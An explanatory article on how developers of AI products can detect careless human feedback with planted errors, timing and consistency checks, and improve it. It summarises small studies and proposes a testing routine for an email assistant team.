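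In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose planting known errors in the work that people review. Anyone who misses them would get a break, a different task or retraining. In an email, the error might be a wrong customer name. Planted errors show whether someone is reading the email, but not whether their opinion of its tone is useful, since no tone is right for everyone.

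A developer who uses too few planted items will misjudge people. Suppose careful annotators get each item right 95% of the time and guessers 50%. If the developer uses four items and allows no mistakes, 19% of careful annotators fail and 6% of guessers pass. With eight items and one mistake allowed, 6% of careful annotators fail and about 4% of guessers pass.

Software can log response times without asking raters to do anything more. A person who rates a 200-word email after two seconds has not read it. Less extreme speeds are weak evidence of careless rating. The students who labelled tweets, for example, sped up most while they still agreed with one another. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise as the work gets more complex. Someone who spends eight seconds on a 50-word email and eight on a 400-word one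 is probably not reading the longer one. This check misses people who leave the window open while they do something else.

Long runs of the same answer are also easy to detect, but the developer has to allow for how common that answer is. If 80% of drafts deserve a thumbs up, an honest user will give ten in a row 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If only half deserve one, the chance is 0.1%. This check won't catch someone who alternates between up and down without reading.

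A "no opinion" option lets people who don't care say so instead of inventing a view, but it also makes it easy for anyone to avoid thinking about the question. Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control*, a guide for designers of AI products, favours a choice between thumbs up and thumbs down, partly because "meh" is hard to act on. But removing the option only mixes indifferent people's clicks with everyone else's. Planted errors also help detect people who aren't reading, because someone who chooses "no opinion" on an email addressed to the wrong customer probably hasn't read it.

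### When people fail the checks

The obvious response to people who give shallow feedback is to discard their answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports dropping 151 of 972 judgements because the pairs were incomplete, the person failed an attention check or their behaviour was otherwise abnormal. These are fairly safe reasons. Excluding people for inconsistency is riskier because, as Ghafouri and colleagues found, it can reverse the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful.

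One risk is that an annotator fails the check by bad luck. If they would agree with themselves 80% of the time in the long run, and the developer gives them ten repeated items and requires at least eight matches, they will fail about a third of the time.

Filtering out inconsistent annotators can also remove a legitimate view. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators always prefer brisk emails, while the other 30 think it depends on who will read them. If the question doesn't mention the reader, those 30 have to imagine one, and their answers vary. The filter leaves only the 70, and the developer concludes that everyone likes brisk emails, when the question itself caused the inconsistency. When many people contradict themselves on the same item, the developer should rewrite the item before removing anyone.

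Tracking people also has drawbacks for them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that it is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to assess performance. They also mention Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people aim for it. If annotators' pay depended on agreeing with their earlier answers, they could earn full pay by always picking the longer draft.

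### Repairs and the evidence for them

Checks can detect poor answers but do little to improve them. Developers and researchers have suggested several ways to get better answers, some with much more evidence than others.

| Repair | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Ask less often | Recommended. The nearest test compared a long and a short phone survey. |
| Ask only when the answer could change something | Tested, but mainly on simulated users |
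| Ask about a specific passage | Tested with 20 people, as one of seven new tools |
| Ask follow-ups that use context | Tested with 7 people |
| Use informal, conversational wording | Tested with 300 people, along with other changes |
| Say what the feedback will change | Recommended |
| Rest or rotate annotators | Recommended. One study simulated a related method. |

The case for asking less often is mostly indirect. Google PAIR advises designers to keep requests "strategic, minimal" and easy to dismiss, because people are usually busy with something else. Fewer people gave up on the shorter phone survey, but that result concerned the number of questions in one call rather than how often people were asked. A direct test would randomly assign users to weekly or monthly questions and compare how carefully they answered after six months.

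Value of information can show a developer which questions to drop, but not how quickly a particular person will tire.

### Asking about one passage

A specific question such as "Is this second sentence too harsh?" gives the user something to look at, while "How does this email read?" invites the answer "fine". In the test of FeedbackGPT, people gave more specific feedback when they could highlight text. They also had six other new tools, so highlighting may explain only part of the gain.

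People may not know what a feedback button refers to. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined 32 products that ask for feedback on AI features, had 24 experts at eBay assess some of them, and showed a new design to 13 eBay users. When a thumb icon sat under a reply with both text and product listings, some people thought it referred to the listings alone, some to the listings and text together, and some to the whole feature. Frik and colleagues recommend a label such as "Share feedback on image". Some of the experts worried that a separate button for each part would confuse people and take more effort.

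Frik and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Xu and colleagues in which feedback on particular modules of a system was more useful for training than feedback on the overall output. This supports asking narrower questions in general, though a module is not the same as a sentence in an email.

### Follow-ups that use context

A system can ask users fewer questions if it records what it can detect automatically. *FeedAIde* (Ebrahimi Pourasad, Saghiri and Maalej, 2026) tested this on an app for a gym's staff. The app's roughly 20 users had submitted only two reports of problems or ideas in more than a year.

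When someone shakes their phone, FeedAIde captures a screenshot, device details and a log of recent actions. A language model suggests up to three things the person may want to report. The person picks one or writes their own, then answers two follow-up questions, each with up to three suggested answers. The model then writes a report for the developer. In the paper's example, a language-learning app has reset someone's daily streak, and the log shows activity in different time zones, so the model generates a question about recent travel.

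Seven employees reported two bugs and two missing features, once with FeedAIde and once with the app's existing text box. Technical trouble cost the researchers one pair of reports, which left 54. Of these, 28 were bug reports, 14 from each system. Two experts rated them from 0 to 2, with these averages:

| Part of the bug report | Text box | FeedAIde |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 0.93 | 1.50 |
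| What should have happened | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Steps to reproduce the problem | 0.14 | 2.00 |

The log supplied the steps automatically, so the follow-up questions didn't cause the largest gain. What should have happened was obvious in both cases (the app shouldn't crash, for instance). Only the better descriptions of what happened could have come from the questions, and the recorded context probably helped there too.

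Of the 13 reports on missing features submitted through FeedAIde, 7 explained the problem behind the request, compared with none of the 13 from the text box. But the experts noticed that the follow-up questions often refined the user's proposed solution instead of asking why they wanted it. An email assistant could make the same mistake by asking a user who requests a shorter email how many words they would like, when the problem is that the main point comes last.

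All seven employees preferred FeedAIde, although its first suggestions matched what they wanted to say only about 30% of the time. Each request took 10 to 20 seconds to load, and a full report needs four requests, so users would wait 40 to 80 seconds in total.

The result is promising, but the study was very small. One of the two raters was also an author, and an author sat beside the participants, who were re-enacting problems the researchers had chosen. The baseline was an empty text box, so a plain form with two fixed questions might have done nearly as well. Suggested answers also carry a risk, because a user who taps the first suggestion every time still produces a fluent, detailed report, and the developer can no longer recognise a shallow answer by its length.

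### Conversational wording

Celino and Re Calegari (2020), in *Submitting surveys via a conversational interface*, tested whether a survey that feels like a chat makes people answer more carefully. They asked 300 people why they took part in paid online studies, using three versions of the survey, none of which used AI. A hundred people got an ordinary web form, a hundred got the same formal statements in a chat window, and a hundred got an informal chat with reworded questions.

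The researchers measured satisficing with a differentiation index, which is higher when a person's answers vary more. A common version is 1 − Σp², where p is the share of a person's answers at each point on the scale. Someone who answers 3 to everything scores 0, and someone who gives half 3s and half 4s scores 0.5. The average scores were 0.65 for the web form, 0.62 for the formal chat and 0.68 for the informal chat, and all three differences were statistically significant.

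The chat window alone made answers slightly more uniform. Celino and Re Calegari suggest this was because the buttons always appeared in the same place, so people could keep clicking without moving the mouse. The informal version did better than the web form, but it also replaced many of the identical scales with stars, sliders and differently labelled buttons. Its advantage may come from this variety rather than the friendly wording.

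The index is also an imperfect measure of care. With 21 questions and five possible answers to each, someone clicking at random would score about 0.76 on average, better than any of the three groups. A small rise could mean more thought or more carelessness, and including questions with known answers would have helped distinguish the two.

In a separate experiment, 200 people tried both a chat and a form version of a mobile banking survey, and about 81% preferred the chat. The chat took slightly longer on average, even though it had 7 questions and the form had 21. A few people found the chat's tone patronising or disliked its "fake friendly" replies.

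Friendly wording may also work better in questions than in answer options. Nearly all of the eBay users preferred short options such as "Technical problem" to full sentences such as "There was a technical problem", which took longer to read and were harder to tell apart.

### Telling people what their answer changes

Most of the products Frik and colleagues examined gave no indication of what would happen to people's feedback. Some eBay users doubted that anyone would read it. The researchers recommend explaining how the company will use the feedback and what the user will gain, such as more relevant suggestions. A message like "Your feedback will help improve the model" mainly describes a benefit to the company.

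Google PAIR's guide ranks five ways for a running app to thank users for feedback. The vaguest is "Thanks for your feedback". A better one promises that the next route won't include hills, and the best shows recommendations that have already changed. The guide warns that people who see no benefit from answering may skip the question or give meaningless answers.

This advice is plausible, since people interviewed by Sharma and colleagues stopped correcting chatbots that didn't improve. But neither source measured whether such messages make people answer more carefully. The eBay users were also testing a prototype using imagined problems, and eBay funded the research and employs two of the four authors.

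The promise also has to be true. An assistant that stores an answer as a note can say that the next draft will be softer, but a developer who adds the answer to thousands of others to train a later model should say only that it may influence future versions.

### Resting and rotating annotators

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, moving people between tasks, and sharing long or high-stakes work among several people. Unlike training people to notice their own fatigue, these measures work even when someone is too tired to realise it. They argue for the measures but don't test them.

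*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) tested a program that chose one of 30 simulated annotators for each item, based on their past accuracy, mood and fatigue. Once an annotator had labelled 50 items within two consecutive work periods, their accuracy fell by 2 points, or by 4 in a second set of tests. It fell by the same amount again after every 20 further items.

Suppose a strong annotator starts at 80% accuracy and a weaker one at 75%. After 90 items, the strong annotator has passed three thresholds. If their accuracy drops 4 points at each threshold, it is now 68%, and the program should switch to the weaker but rested annotator. If it drops 2 points at each, it is 74%, and switching hardly matters.

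Mortágua reports that the program reduced labelling errors and, to a lesser extent, made the resulting model more accurate. But she assumed the size of the fatigue effect because she found no suitable measurements, and the program used the same assumption to choose annotators. The simulation shows that a developer who knows how fast people tire can use that knowledge to reduce errors. Measuring how fast they tire would require real annotators, and recording their moods would add to the surveillance that Mitchell and colleagues worry about.

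### A routine for a small team

Suppose a team of four runs an email assistant with 2,000 users and can pay five part-time annotators. The team could combine these checks and repairs as follows. Nobody has tested the whole routine, and the thresholds are only starting points.

1. The team picks half of the users at random to receive questions. The other half never gets any.
2. The assistant asks only when it has two versions of a sentence, can't tell which the user would prefer, and would write the next draft differently depending on the answer. It asks each user at most once every two weeks. If someone dismisses two questions in a row, it leaves them alone for three months.
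3. The question is "Which would you rather send?" The two versions appear in random order, with "No preference" as a third choice and an optional box for comments. There is no follow-up, because each one lengthens the exchange.
4. The next draft applies the answer, and a short note says so, such as "Softer opening, as you chose last time".
5. Each annotator compares 200 pairs of drafts a month, with no more than 50 in one sitting. Of these, 40 are pairs from an earlier week in reversed order, and eight have a known answer. The software also logs response times and long runs.

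The checks are expensive, taking up nearly a quarter of the annotators' work, but the five annotators produce a total of 200 reversed pairs a month. The planted errors appear only in the annotators' pairs, because a user might send an error to a customer.

| Result | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Annotators agree with themselves on fewer than 65% of reversed pairs | Stops using the question and rewrites it |
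| An annotator gets two or more of the eight known answers wrong | Offers a break or other work, then tests again |
| Response times or runs look odd | Talks to the annotator, but discards nothing on this evidence alone |
| More than half of users dismiss the question or have no preference | Drops the question |
| After three months, users who get questions rewrite as many drafts as those who don't | Stops asking users |

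If every answer were either firm or a coin toss, 65% agreement would mean that only 30% were firm. With 200 reversed pairs, the margin of error on that 65% is about 7 points. For a single annotator with 40 pairs, it is about 15 points, so the team shouldn't remove anyone based on their agreement rate alone.

The comparison between users who get questions and users who don't matters most, because it measures whether asking helps. Suppose 30% of users who get no questions rewrite the opening of a given draft. With 1,000 users in each group, the rate among those who get questions has to be about 4 percentage points lower before the team can rule out chance.

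Even then, people who have answered questions may simply be reading less carefully, as Zheng and colleagues found. The team should have annotators count the wrong names, dates and prices in several hundred sent emails from each group, with the users' permission and without knowing which group the emails came from. If users who get questions let more of these errors through, the team should stop asking, even if those users are rewriting less.
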